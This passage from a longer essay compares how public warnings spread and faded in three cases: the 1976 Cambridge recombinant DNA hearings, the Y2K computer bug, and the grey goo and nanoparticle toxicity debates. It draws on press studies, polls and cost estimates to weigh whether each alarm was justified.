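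Vellucci had fought Harvard for years. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that he once proposed paving Harvard Yard for a parking lot. He told reporters that anything might come out of the laboratory, even something that could crawl, "such as a Frankenstein". Scientists found this absurd, but he also had more practical concerns. Jonathan King, a molecular biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), remembered that many of Vellucci's relatives worked in the university's laboratories, some of them washing glassware. They would have been among the first people exposed to anything that escaped.

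The hearing on June 23 filled City Hall. High school students sang "This Land Is Your Land", protesters held a banner reading "No recombination without representation", and television crews filmed it. Vellucci told the scientists not to use their "alphabet" of abbreviations and asked for a guarantee of zero risk. Mark Ptashne, whose research at Harvard was at stake, replied that no recombinant DNA experiment had ever produced a known dangerous organism, and that the risks were smaller than those of crossing the street. David Clem, a councillor, asked Ptashne what the hell he planned to do if an experiment did produce one.

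Neither side's best line was much use as evidence. Vellucci's demand for zero risk would have ruled out any activity. The clean record Ptashne cited covered only about three years, during which researchers had postponed the experiments that worried them most. King's testimony was more useful because it described what happened in actual laboratories. He told the council that people in his own laboratory got sick and that its staff poured *Salmonella* down the drain without decontaminating it.

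Singer, who had helped to raise the alarm in 1973, also testified. She defended research done under the NIH rules, which came out that same day, and told the council she was surprised to find herself among those who were supposedly unconcerned. Her view of the hazard had not changed much, but an audience that wanted to hear either "safe" or "dangerous" was not very receptive to it.

Several eminent scientists took the critics' side in print that year. Erwin Chargaff, whose chemistry had helped Watson and Francis Crick work out the structure of DNA, warned in a letter to *Science* in June that no one can call back a new form of life. In August the biochemist Liebe Cavalieri wrote a long article for the *New York Times Magazine*, "New Strains of Life—or Death". It reached far more laypeople than Chargaff's letter, but it cannot have caused the hearing, which took place two months earlier. George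 Wald, a Nobel laureate at Harvard, and his wife, the biologist Ruth Hubbard, had more influence in Cambridge because they were there. TIME's *Doomsday*, a cover story of April 1977, reported that the couple had urged Vellucci on. Vellucci said that since Nobel Prize winners disagreed, the decision fell to laymen like him, and he would side with those who objected.

### Why a journal letter failed and a city hearing succeeded

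One common explanation is that Americans had stopped trusting experts. A Cambridge Day article for the fiftieth anniversary of the hearings lists as reasons Vietnam, Watergate and the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977), published in the magazine of Science for the People, adds industrial pollutants such as PCBs and the pesticide Kepone. Distrust affected how people understood the scientists' caution. Bob Neer, a Cambridge resident who later helped write the city's rules for private companies, says that many took the voluntary pause as an admission of guilt.

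But distrust cannot explain the difference between 1973 and 1976. The Tuskegee study had been public knowledge for more than a year when Singer and Söll's letter appeared, and the Senate's Watergate hearings had been on television all summer. The public was already suspicious, but it did not hear about the letter.

A public warning from an insider is not enough either. In 1969 Jonathan Beckwith and James Shapiro of Harvard isolated a single gene, then held a press conference to denounce their achievement as "far more frightening than hopeful". They feared eugenics and other abuses by governments. The *New York Times* covered the warning but compared the danger to that of the discovery of fire, and other scientists were hostile or amused. Shapiro announced that he was leaving science. Research went on as before, and the warning faded. The two men had described misuses far in the future, and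 readers had no decision to make about them.

Cambridge had a particular building, a council with the power to block it and residents who would bear the risk without having chosen it. King recalls that the matter was "kind of an abstract issue" before the hearings, and he doesn't remember reporters interviewing him until afterward. The dispute also gave people someone to be angry with, a rich university that had not consulted its neighbors, and Berger and Milkman's results suggest that anger helps a story spread. Asilomar's narrow agenda may also have helped, since a germ in the sewer is easier to picture than the ethics of altering evolution. At a national forum in 1977, Wald said that people turned to safety "with relief" because it was a smaller and more manageable subject.

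The University of Michigan also planned a recombinant DNA laboratory, and faculty critics forced a public forum there in the spring of 1976. According to Park and Thacher, the forum lasted two days, with over 600 people present throughout. Ann Arbor had a planned laboratory, expert critics and a large crowd a few months before Cambridge did, but its debate never became nearly as famous. The main difference was that the university ran the forum and made the decision, while in Cambridge elected politicians did both, under a mayor who was good on television. With only two towns to compare, we can't tell how much the mayor's talent mattered, as opposed to the fame of Harvard and MIT, or luck.

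### What studies of the press found

Peterson's counts allow a rough check on whether alarming coverage drove the controversy. She classified each statement that the three newsmagazines attributed to a source as about harm, about benefit, or neutral.

| Year | Stories | Statements | About harm | About benefit | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 | 6 | 83% | 0% | 17% |
| 1975 | 2 | 17 | 29% | 17% | 54% |
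| 1976 | 7 | 62 | 29% | 24% | 47% |
| 1977 | 7 | 79 | 28% | 31% | 41% |
| 1978 | 0 | 0 | – | – | – |
| 1979 | 3 | 19 | 10% | 53% | 37% |

The number of stories more than tripled in the year of the Cambridge hearings, but the share of statements about harm stayed the same, so coverage in 1976 and 1977 grew without becoming more one-sided. However, the method gives Vellucci's Frankenstein the same weight as a dry remark about air locks, and it takes no account of a cover story with "Doomsday" in its title. Peterson also cites research by Allan Mazur, who found that more coverage of a disputed technology tends to turn the public against it even when the stories are balanced, because people take any hint of risk seriously. If Mazur is right, the magazines could have alarmed readers even with balanced stories.

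In a 1981 study that Peterson summarizes, Nancy Pfund and Laura Hofstadter examined a wider range of publications: seven newspapers, ten magazines and six scientific and medical periodicals from 1976 to early 1980. From late 1976 to mid-1977, stories regularly quoted dissenting experts and laypeople. In late 1977, the most quoted sources became scientists with companies, venture capitalists and corporate chairmen. Pfund and Hofstadter saw a bias in how reporters chose their sources, since a journalist who relies on leading scientists may not want to offend them by quoting their critics. Rae Goodell, who studied the same period, put more weight on scientists' lobbying against restrictive laws. Reassuring evidence about the hazard was also arriving at about the same time, which gave reporters some reason to quote fewer people who said the danger was grave, and neither account rules out this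 more innocent cause.

Scholars also disagreed about the press arrangements at Asilomar. *Science as Ideology* (Dornan, 1987) notes that June Goodfield praised the arrangements for producing informed coverage and keeping the more sensational publications away, while Michael Altimore (1982) and Goodell (1986) challenged that view. Goodell argued that science writers depended on scientists and adopted their priorities. The low count for 1975 is consistent with either view. A small group of well-briefed reporters wrote careful stories, and the subject stayed largely among people who already followed science.

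### The review board and the evidence on risk

At the end of the hearings, Vellucci proposed a two-year ban on all recombinant DNA work in Cambridge. The council instead stopped the higher-risk experiments for three months, later extended to six, and set up a review board of residents with no stake in the research, including an engineer, a physician and a nun who worked as a nurse. The board heard 75 hours of testimony, deliberated for another 25 and reported in January 1977. It unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's, with monitoring of laboratory workers' health and checks for escaped organisms.

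In February the council wrote nearly all of the board's recommendations into law, and Vellucci voted for it. The ordinance covered privately funded work, which the NIH rules did not. The residents on the board had accepted the narrow question they were assigned, but they objected to its limits, writing in their report that the social and ethical questions went beyond their assignment and deserved the widest possible discussion.

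The board is some evidence that laypeople did not simply panic. After months of listening to both sides, seven of them came close to the position that Singer had defended in June. Park and Thacher, who would have liked a tougher result, thought the board had shown that non-experts could judge experts. In The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*, Wald likewise defended the moratorium for bringing the issue to the public. He said that "everything possible is done" to persuade people that it is beyond them.

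Eight other cities and two states passed their own laws. New York's legislature approved a restrictive bill, but Governor Hugh Carey vetoed it in the summer of 1977 after lobbying by biologists that Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) calls "furious." Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills that year, but none became law.

Meanwhile researchers were testing each step that would lead to the feared accident. Most of them used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that had lived in laboratories since the 1920s. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, specialists concluded that there was no serious prospect of turning K-12 into a dangerous gut germ. Two British scientists had already presented some of this evidence at the Asilomar conference, where they said K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria, but Fredrickson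 writes that the debate moved too fast for people to take such points in. By the time of the Falmouth meeting, other researchers had also bred the crippled strain that Asilomar called for, which could be killed by bile, detergent or sunlight.

The most direct tests took place in a P4 laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, a former center for germ warfare research. Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumors in mice, into *E. coli* and fed the bacteria to mice. The mice did not become infected. The experiment was close to the accident Pollack had feared in 1971, with mice in place of people. The researchers tested only one virus, but they had chosen polyoma because it infects mice so easily, which made the test demanding.

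The NIH began to relax its rules substantially at the end of 1978, and Fredrickson, then its director, says they were wound down over the three years from 1979. Harvard's laboratory never opened for recombinant DNA work, because by the time it was ready the experiments no longer required such a facility. Susan Wright, one of the faculty critics in Ann Arbor, later wrote *Molecular Politics*, a history that treats the settling of the hazard question as partly political. Scientists who wanted to get on with their work did organize the meetings where it was declared safe. That is a reason to check their reasoning, but the results of the mouse experiments do not depend on anyone's motives.

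Some signers of the 1974 letter later regretted its tone. Boyer told the Science History Institute for its 2025 program that "we all perhaps overreacted somewhat", and Cohen said that the group had drawn its concerns "out of thin air". But in a 1977 interview quoted by the Institute, Berg said that the pause had been right at the time, though he did not know what he would do if he had to decide again. Capron compares the early rules to the start of a pandemic, when people wiped down their groceries because nobody yet knew how the disease spread.

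The restrictions also did less economic damage than scientists had feared. Vellucci cut the ribbon at one of Cambridge's first biotechnology firms and said he liked recombinant DNA experiments, "particularly when they pay taxes". The city now has more than 250 such firms, and King believes that companies came partly because its rules were clear and settled.

Cambridge Day reports no known public health crisis from recombinant DNA anywhere in the fifty years since the hearings. Precautions cannot explain all of that record, because most of those years came after the NIH relaxed them. But the record and the mouse experiments concern accidents. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who took part in the early research, says the debate was almost entirely about accidental release and ignored deliberate misuse, including bioterrorism. He considers the fear both overblown and "under blown", and he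 still favors thorough regulation.

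## The Y2K computer bug: two decades of neglect, then worldwide repairs

The warning about recombinant DNA went from a journal letter to national news in three years. The warning that computers would misread the year 2000, or "Y2K", took more than twenty years to become national news, although it was easy to understand and the date was certain.

### How a two-digit year goes wrong

Early programmers stored years as two digits, such as 99 for 1999, to save space. Punched cards held only 80 characters, and working memory in 1960 cost roughly a million times what it did in the late 1990s, according to The New York Review of Books. Invention & Technology's *Why You Need To Understand Y2k* (1999) estimated that leaving out the "19" saved about 1% of all storage space, and argued that the real puzzle is why the habit lasted so long.

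Trouble starts when a program subtracts one year from another. To find the age of someone born in 1955, it would calculate

99 − 55 = 44 in 1999, but 00 − 55 = −55 in 2000.

A program that reaches an impossible number may stop or keep using it. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) gives examples of both. Payroll software at the German Opera in Berlin treated a child born in 1995 as 95 years old and denied the parents a family subsidy. A video store in New York State billed a customer $91,250 for renting one film for 100 years. Date comparisons also failed, and an automated radio station in New Zealand kept replaying the 11 p.m. news from New Year's Eve because 99 is larger than 00.

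Programmers could repair a program by expanding every year to four digits. A cheaper method, called windowing, was to make the program read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. Neither method was difficult in a single program, but finding all the dates was hard, because many were in old software that nobody had documented or in "embedded" chips inside elevators, alarms and industrial controllers. One oil company had more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms.

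### Warnings that stayed inside the industry

Robert Bemer, an IBM programmer who helped write the business language COBOL, encountered the problem in the late 1950s, when a group of Mormons wanted to use computers for genealogy. Time's *The History And The Hype* reports that he gave COBOL a way to store four-digit years, but other programmers ignored it. In 1960 he and 47 other computer scientists began lobbying for four-digit years. The White House told the National Bureau of Standards to settle the question in 1967, and according to Time the bureau kept two digits under pressure from the Pentagon.

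Bemer then published his warning in two articles, "What's the Date?" in the *Honeywell Computer Journal* in 1971 and "Time and the Computer" in the more widely read *Interface Age* in 1979 (Online Archive of California, *Guide to the Robert (Bob) Bemer papers*). *Time* reports that he met only derision, and he retired in 1982. Murray and Murray (1984), in *Computers in crisis*, offered advice on "how to avert the coming worldwide computer systems collapse". Theirs was the first book on the subject, according to Chen (2014), whose New Museum project *Computers in Crisis* borrowed its title.

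People inside companies fared no better. In 1986, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson was in charge of communications security at a British bank, which was installing new accounting software. According to Anderson's *The Millennium Bug* (1999), his boss warned that the software used two-digit dates and would start to fail in 1999, beginning with 180-day deposits. Senior managers replied furiously that the board had already approved the plan. The boss resigned within months, and the bank later spent a fortune on the repairs he had predicted.

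These warnings failed even though experts accepted them. Anderson's department had been teaching students about the bug since the mid-1970s. Peter de Jager, the Canadian consultant who eventually made it famous, told Computable that he had heard of it before he graduated in 1979, and that everyone in computing knew but hardly anyone publicized it. Most assumed that someone would replace the old programs before 2000. A manager who paid for repairs in 1979 would also have spent that year's budget to spare an unknown successor trouble twenty-one years later. The early warnings failed despite language as alarming as "worldwide computer systems collapse".

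De Jager's first article, in March 1993, got little attention. His second, which *Computerworld* published that September under the headline "Doomsday 2000", got a lot. It opened with a driver who sees a crash coming and can't stop, a passage RVS quotes at length. De Jager told IT World Canada that he didn't write the headline and that he was neither the first nor the only person to raise the issue, but "certainly the loudest". The headline probably helped, though the Murrays' title shows that an alarming title is not enough to attract readers.

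Even then, the news mostly reached people who worked with computers. Thomas cites a May 1995 survey of 535 British organizations in which 70% of computing managers were fully aware of the problem but only 15% of senior managers were. Just 8% of the organizations had checked all their systems.

### What changed after 1995

The fixed date alone cannot explain why people started to listen, because it had been fixed all along. But it was now much closer. By 1996 the managers who would have to deal with the failures were already in their jobs, and some systems that processed future dates had begun to fail. About 10% of the machines that read Visa cards could not handle cards that expired after 1999, and Visa asked its banks to stop issuing such cards for a while. In Minnesota, a computer invited 104-year-old Mary Bandar to join a class for four-year-olds because she was born in "88". Such stories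 were funny and easy to retell, and they showed that the fault was real.

Auditors did more to get company directors to act. By 1997 most audit firms had told their clients that they might not be able to approve the accounts unless the clients could show that essential systems would work in 2000. Directors who had ignored their technicians for years now demanded assurances from suppliers, who had to ask their own suppliers, so companies were asked about the problem whether or not anyone there had read de Jager. In June 1998 the construction company Bovis wrote to warn the owners of 870 buildings that their heating, alarms and power connections might fail.

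Governments joined in at about the same time. President Clinton created a Y2K council in February 1998, the G8 summit discussed the bug that May, and the British government sent a pamphlet to every household, according to Archives of IT. Editors could now report official action as well as a prediction.

Magazines for general readers explained the bug at length. The Wilson Quarterly's *Chronologically Incorrect* compared computers to a deranged convict who mistakes other people's lip movements for insults and acts accordingly. Prospect's *The year 2000 bomb* discussed whether the threat was all hype, and quoted a consultant whose firm had found date faults in 64.2% of 4,000 popular software packages. The CBS television program *60 Minutes* ended its Thanksgiving 1998 report with an expert who expected "a few pretty bad situations" but no catastrophe. He later wrote in MIT Technology Review's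 *Why 2K?* (1999) that most people would prefer a more mesmerizing forecast, and that most stories were scarier than his.

Many of those spreading the warning also had something to sell. Some suppliers refused to certify equipment that they knew contained no clock, so that customers would replace it. In *You've got to be Kidding!*, published on a web page sponsored by a Y2K trade show, de Jager (1997) asked lay readers to imagine a world without air traffic or traffic lights. Bemer came out of retirement with a repair product (Swaine, 1998, *A Chat with Bob Bemer*), but he had published his first warning more than twenty-five years earlier. Commercial interest helps to explain how loud the warnings became in the late 1990s, but not how they began.

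The round number also drew religious believers to the warning. LA Weekly profiled the Christian writer Gary North, whose website combined detailed predictions of collapse with hundreds of links. The Irish Times' *Why computers might have to party like it's still 1999 the bug* said that millennial prophecies seemed for a while to have found a scientific basis. But the date was the same in Italy, where the head of the national Y2K committee estimated in 1999 that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. The economist John Quiggin cites that estimate in *The Y2K scare*. He thinks alarm spread mainly among English-speaking countries because their people read one another's news and because their shared legal tradition makes it easy to sue over a foreseeable failure.

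Quiggin also points out that the panic had no villain. Few people blamed the programmers who had saved space in the 1960s. In 1976, Cambridge residents could be angry with Harvard over its laboratory, but Y2K became far better known than the laboratory did. A warning can evidently spread without a culprit if auditors, regulators and employers are all obliged to pass it on.

### More awareness, less concern

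Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, told his clients that public concern about the bug "can only increase as January 1 approaches". In *Y2K*, Sandman (1999) described the bug as involuntary, unfamiliar, dreaded and potentially catastrophic, with little public control over it, which is close to the definition of a dread risk.

The opposite happened. Gallup (1999) asked Americans about the bug four times in the year before the date:

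| Survey | Had heard "a great deal" about Y2K | Expected major problems |
|---|---|---|
| December 1998 | 39% | 34% |
| March 1999 | 56% | 21% |
| August 1999 | 64% | 11% |
| November 1999 | 70% | 12% |

When another question asked people to choose among possible outcomes, Gallup (1999) found that the share expecting either deadly disasters or serious economic and social disruption fell from 34% in December 1998 to 18% the following August. Measured concern depends on the wording, though. On December 28, 1999, 37% told Gallup that major disruption from computer errors was likely, although far fewer thought it very likely. Education seems to have made little difference. In June 1998, before the decline, Gallup found college graduates about as concerned as everyone else.

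The trend was the same elsewhere. In New Zealand, Scoop's *Massive Y2K Survey* reported 99% awareness in September 1999, but concern had fallen from 48% to 35%. In Wisconsin, the share of people who thought there was too much coverage rose from 35% to 51% between spring and fall, according to the St. Norbert College Survey Center's *Y2K Computer Problem* (1999).

The psychologist Donald MacGregor studied the American response in *Public response to Y2K* (2003), a chapter in a book on social amplification. The chapter's subtitle also mentions "risk adaptation". Newspaper predictions ranged from a day or two of trouble at the bank to the failure of electricity, telephones and food distribution. The National Science Foundation (1999) paid for a series of surveys that year to track how people's views changed as the information changed. Researchers can rarely do this when studying risk because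 nobody knows the date of an accident in advance.

Journalists did little to bring about the calm. Anderson complained in December 1999 that his warnings of 1997 and 1998 had received "massive coverage", while reporters found his later reassurance boring. By November the US government had good reason to expect few disruptions anywhere in the world. *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (Umpleby, 2017) reports that when people asked the press why it had not publicized this, the answer was "Good news is no news". But the public had other evidence. Gallup (1999) found widespread confidence in the preparations of government and large companies, and several dates on which consultants had predicted failures, including January 1 and September 9, 1999, passed quietly. Alarm faded before reassurance in 1999, when people could watch what happened, although it had outlasted reassurance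 in the chain experiments, where participants had only one another's messages to go on.

### What it cost and what broke

No one properly totaled the cost of the repairs. MacGregor gives media estimates of about $100 billion for the United States and $450 billion for the world. Thomas puts the world total between $300 billion and $500 billion but admits that the evidence is poor. Australia's official estimate was 12 billion Australian dollars, which Quiggin suspects is too high because the national government spent only 544 million on its own program. For individual firms, though, repairs usually cost less than 1% of operating revenue, according to Umpleby, a George Washington University researcher who studied the preparations.

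The date change itself caused many small failures and a few serious ones. At a conference of Y2K managers in late January 2000, Umpleby heard that 80% of failures had been insignificant, 16% had briefly interrupted a service and 4% had interrupted one significantly. Fifteen nuclear reactors reportedly shut down in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States. Three dialysis machines stopped in Egypt, and staff soon fixed them. Because of a faulty repair, the Pentagon could not process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours and received very little data from five satellites for several days.

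In the worst known case, a computer system in nine British hospitals began to miscalculate the ages of pregnant women in January 2000. Because age affects the chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome, more than 150 women got wrong test results, including some at high risk who were told they needed no further tests. The error came to light only after a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition.

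### Were the repairs needed?

In September 1999, Quiggin said in the *Australian Financial Review* that the bug might never cause problems. After it caused few, *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) argued that most of the money spent on repairs had been wasted. He wrote that organizations should have repaired in advance only the few systems that could not be allowed to stop, and fixed the rest if they failed. This approach, called "fix on failure", is how they deal with most bugs.

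Quiggin's best evidence comes from organizations that did little to prepare. The United States had more than 23 million small businesses, and surveys had shown that many were not ready, but few reported any trouble. The president's Y2K council replied that firms rarely report problems they fix quickly, and that over 70% of companies had already had Y2K glitches before January 1, 2000, without the public noticing. Quiggin took this reply as a description of "fix on failure", or repairing systems only once they fail, working.

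Anderson's audit of Cambridge University supports him, and it has the advantage of having been done before anyone knew the outcome. The university had over 150 departments, colleges and institutes, with equipment ranging from office computers to particle accelerators. It replaced some devices that would have failed, including alarms and instruments for measuring radiation, but Anderson concluded that none of the bugs would have seriously affected its operations if left until January. If an electronic door lock failed, for example, staff could fit a metal one in half an hour. However, manufacturers had already supplied patches for the most expensive machines, such as medical scanners, so the low risk at Cambridge was partly due to repairs that others had made.

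Engineers give the same explanation for Italy, which Quiggin treats as an industrial country that had very few problems despite doing very little to prepare. Italy's Y2K coordinator had no office, staff or budget for months after his appointment in late 1998. When he finally asked the main utilities about their systems, they told him, "It's been fixed." According to Umpleby, multinational companies had been working with the utilities for some time, and nobody had told the government. Late starters also paid less, because automated tools cut the cost of repairing a line of code to a few cents. Programmers had expected it to rise from $1 or $2 in 1996 to over $4 in 1998.

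Spending figures allow a rough check. The International Data Corporation estimated that Italy spent $2.5 billion on Y2K in 1999, or $97 per telephone line, against $195 in the United States. So Italy did not ignore the bug. But 1999 was the last year of a long American effort and probably most of the Italian one. If the whole American program cost $100 billion, it came to about

$100 billion / 172 million lines ≈ $580 per line,

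six times the Italian figure. Telephone lines are a crude measure of how many computers a country has, and the estimates come from different sources. Still, they suggest that Italy got through on a fraction of the American effort, though a fraction worth billions of dollars.

Quiggin responded to the claim that Italy relied on other people's work by arguing that, if this was possible, Australia should have done the same. That may be right for Australia alone, but not every country could have done it, since somebody had to find the faulty devices and write the tools. What happened in Russia and Ukraine also fits the engineers' account better than Quiggin's claim that Eastern Europe almost entirely ignored the problem. Umpleby reports that in the spring of 1999 reactor monitoring systems in both countries could not handle the year 2000 date, and that American and European organizations helped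 local engineers repair essential equipment.

Quiggin also argued from evidence available beforehand. Leap years had caused date errors for decades, he wrote, and the lack of publicity suggested that all of these errors were minor. But Thomas quotes a report of a serious one at an aluminum smelter, where control software subtracted the number of days already counted from 366. On December 31, 1996, the 366th day of a leap year, the result was zero instead of the positive number the software needed, and it shut the plant down, damaging equipment. A sister plant with the same software avoided the problem because its staff heard about the failure in time to override the system by hand.

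Quiggin also argued that the absence of critical failures in 1999 was decisive. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur that year, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since no critical system had failed in 1999, he concluded that none would fail in 2000. But if one critical failure was expected in 1999, there was still a 37% chance of seeing none, and about two would be expected in 2000. His conclusion also came late. If the United States spent about $100 billion in all, and $34 billion of it in 1999, then about two-thirds of the money had been spent before his evidence existed.

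The prevention problem is less severe here than it might have been, because engineers could test systems by setting their clocks forward. A Swedish utility set the computers at a nuclear plant to January 1, 2000, and they shut down the reactor. When Chrysler did the same at a Michigan assembly plant in 1997, the security system stopped anyone from entering or leaving. These tests show that some unrepaired systems would have failed, but not that the failures would have spread from one industry to another, as the worst predictions required. Thomas, who led Deloitte's international Y2K business and so had a stake in the answer, accepts that systems were less tightly connected than he and others had feared. He also accepts that people exaggerated the threat, some to sell things and some to get attention for repairs.

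Before 2000, careful experts could only give odds. In July 1998 Anderson put the chance of serious national disruption in Britain at about 5% and the chance of no measurable damage at 20%. When Joe Weiss of the Electric Power Research Institute was asked afterward why nobody had told people that the grid would work, he answered, "We did not know that it would work." Given this uncertainty, it was sensible to repair power stations in advance, even if they would have been fine without repairs. Quiggin's proposal to fix on failure exempted such systems, so he disagrees with the engineers mainly about ordinary offices and equipment. His case is the better one when a failure there is obvious and easy to fix, like a wrong date on an invoice. But fix on failure did not protect the women in the British hospitals, because for months nobody knew that anything had failed.

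No one knows how much of the money was wasted, because governments did not try to find out. Australia's final report ran to 17 pages and contained no comparison of costs and benefits. In a January 2024 YouGov poll of Americans aged 30 and over, 68% called Y2K an exaggerated problem that had wasted time and resources, while 14% called it a serious problem that people had managed well. Only 32% recalled being concerned themselves, but 72% recalled that most other people were.

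## Grey goo and toxic nanoparticles: two warnings about one technology

Nanotechnology, or engineering at the scale of billionths of a meter, drew two very different warnings. One was that tiny machines able to copy themselves might consume every living thing on Earth. The other was that particles already in factories and sunscreens might damage people's lungs or brains. Both warnings circulated in the early 2000s, sometimes in the same newspaper article, so we can compare how a spectacular warning and a dull one fared when both concerned the same technology.

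### A machine that copies itself

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler described an imaginary machine called an assembler, smaller than a living cell. It looks like a box with a stubby robot arm about a hundred atoms long. Conveyors bring molecules to the arm, a tape controls where the arm places them, and each one bonds on contact with the structure being built. An assembler with the instructions and equipment to copy itself would be a replicator.

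Drexler estimated how fast one could work, in a passage that Freitas and Merkle (2004) reprint in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. He put the arms, the tape reader and a simple computer at under 150 million atoms in total, then assumed a billion to be safe. He also assumed that the machine could place a million atoms a second, since a fast enzyme handles almost that many molecules. It would then copy itself in

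1,000,000,000 atoms / 1,000,000 atoms per second = 1,000 seconds,

or about 17 minutes. If only the first machine made copies, there would be 36 of them after ten hours. But the copies make copies too, so the number doubles every 1,000 seconds, and after ten hours it is

2³⁶ ≈ 68.7 billion.

The 68.7 billion replicators would still be too light to notice. If each were made of a billion carbon atoms, it would weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, and together they would weigh around a thousandth of a gram. After 66 doublings, or a little over 18 hours, they would weigh more than a metric ton. After 138 doublings, or about 38 hours, they would outweigh the Earth.

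The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to anything that keeps doubling. *E. coli* divides about as quickly as Drexler's replicator, and it too would outweigh the planet within two days if it never ran out of food. Drexler himself said that the bottle of chemicals in his example would run dry long before then. The danger therefore depended on his claim in a later chapter that artificial "bacteria" could be tough enough to live on almost anything, outcompete real ones and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". He called this grey goo to suggest that something able to wipe out life might be less interesting than crabgrass, though the machines need not be grey or gooey. The scenario takes up two paragraphs and a note in the book.

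### From the book to the front pages

American newspapers rarely covered nanotechnology at first. *Metaphor Usage in Early Press Coverage of Nanotechnology* (Ten Eyck and Hernandez, 2009) found only 18 articles on the subject from 1986 to 1995 in a news archive. The archive probably covered fewer newspapers in those years, but the number is still tiny. One of the articles, published in the *Washington Post* in 1987, described the real threat as deliberate abuse by armies and terrorists rather than an accident.

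In April 2000, *Wired* ran a cover story, *Why the future doesn't need us*, by Bill Joy, the co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than bombs in one respect, because their products could multiply. Grey goo, he wrote, could result from "a simple laboratory accident". He thought the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within 20 years, but none had been built by 2020. Joy called for "relinquishment", meaning that researchers should give up work on self-replicating technologies. Kurzweil (2000), the inventor whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, replied in *Promise and Peril* that such technologies were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and oversight instead.

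Joy had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, so nobody could easily dismiss him as an enemy of technology. But on nanotechnology he was closer to an educated layperson. He had read *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s and found it calming because it described a future in which so many problems would be solved. Physicists later persuaded him that the technology might never work. In 1999 one of them told him that electronics made from single molecules had become practical. Joy went back to the book and was dismayed at how little he remembered of its long section on dangers. He was an attentive reader, but he took the warning seriously only when the technology seemed close, more than ten years after he first read it. Company directors had treated Y2K in much the same way.

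American newspaper articles on nanotechnology rose from 75 in 1999 to 239 in 2000 and 1,490 in 2004. Joy's warning explains little of this increase, because the US government was also launching a large research program in 2000 and most of the coverage was positive. Ten Eyck and Hernandez classified 683 of the articles and judged 55% positive and only 5% negative. Among 225 articles that used a metaphor, they found 54 that compared something to a human hair and 2 that mentioned grey goo.

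Michael Crichton, who also wrote *Jurassic Park*, brought the scenario to more people with his novel *Prey*, published in November 2002. In University of Toronto Magazine's summary, swarms of tiny, flying, evolving robots infect people and cause them to melt. Two months after the novel came out, the ETC Group, a small Canadian advocacy organization, published an 80-page report, *The Big Down*, calling for a moratorium on nanotechnology research until safety rules were in place. The group was good at publicity. Under an earlier name, it had coined the word "terminator" for a technique that made Monsanto's genetically modified seeds sterile, and the outcry led Monsanto to drop its plans to sell the technique.

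Grey goo was a small part of ETC's case. In *Nanotech and the Precautionary Prince*, ETC Group wrote that four of the 80 pages discussed the kind of manufacturing that could lead to it. The rest covered subjects such as toxic particles, jobs and monopolies. ETC's director, Pat Mooney, told Phillips (2003) that the real threat was "green goo", because living things such as yeast can already reproduce. *Times Higher Education* still ran Phillips's article in March 2003 under a headline that linked ETC to grey goo, *The 'grey-goo' gang takes on humanity's little helpers*.

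### What the Prince said and what people heard

At the end of April 2003, newspapers reported that Prince Charles, then heir to the British throne, was worried about nanotechnology. He later recalled the headlines as "Prince fears grey goo nightmare". He had previously campaigned against genetically modified food, and the British public had recently learned from mad cow disease that official assurances about safety could be wrong. Editors could therefore fit the new technology into a familiar story.

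People disagreed about where the Prince had got the idea. ETC said he had ordered several copies of *The Big Down*. Highfield (2003), in *Small cause for concern*, blamed *Prey*, which Jonathon Porritt, one of the Prince's advisers, had read on holiday. But Highfield quotes Porritt as worrying about "new materials never before identified in nature", which sound more like nanoparticles than robots.

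In *An article by HRH The Prince of Wales on nanotechnology*, published in the *Independent on Sunday* in July 2004, the Prince said he had never used the term "grey goo" and did not believe that tiny robots would devour the planet. He asked who would bear the risks of the new materials, who would be liable for any harm, and whether companies might patent nature. He also complained that only about 5% of the European Union's nanotechnology research money went to environmental, social and ethical questions. His denial came some fifteen months after the headlines, so he may have been playing down his earlier views. But the words that Gibson quoted at the time, in *Prince Charles must not bring his prejudice to the nanotechnology debate*, were "enormous environmental and social risks", which do not mention robots. Gibson still told readers that the Prince had a nightmare vision of grey goo.

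So the message changed much as messages about triclosan did in the laboratory chains. Most of the content disappeared, and a frightening detail that took up a twentieth of ETC's report came to stand for the whole. Unlike in the chains, the goo also survived because it was useful to people who wanted to reassure the public, since it was the easiest part to refute. In *Nanotech Un-gooed!*, ETC Group complained that industry and Nobel laureates were knocking down a "straw man" while ignoring the possible toxicity of particles already in production. The complaint has some force, although the same document warned of a "Green Goo" catastrophe and predicted that some form of molecular manufacturing would arrive sooner than anyone thought.

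### Could anyone build it?

The best-known critic of the assembler was Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering buckyballs, soccer-ball-shaped molecules of 60 carbon atoms. He and Drexler argued in four letters, which Chemical & Engineering News published in December 2003 with an introduction by Baum (*Nanotechnology*, 2003).

Smalley had two objections, which he called "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers". To control a chemical reaction, a machine would have to guide both the atom it was adding and the atoms around it. That would take many fingers, and because they would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit in the space. They would also be too sticky, because an atom might bond to a finger and not come off.

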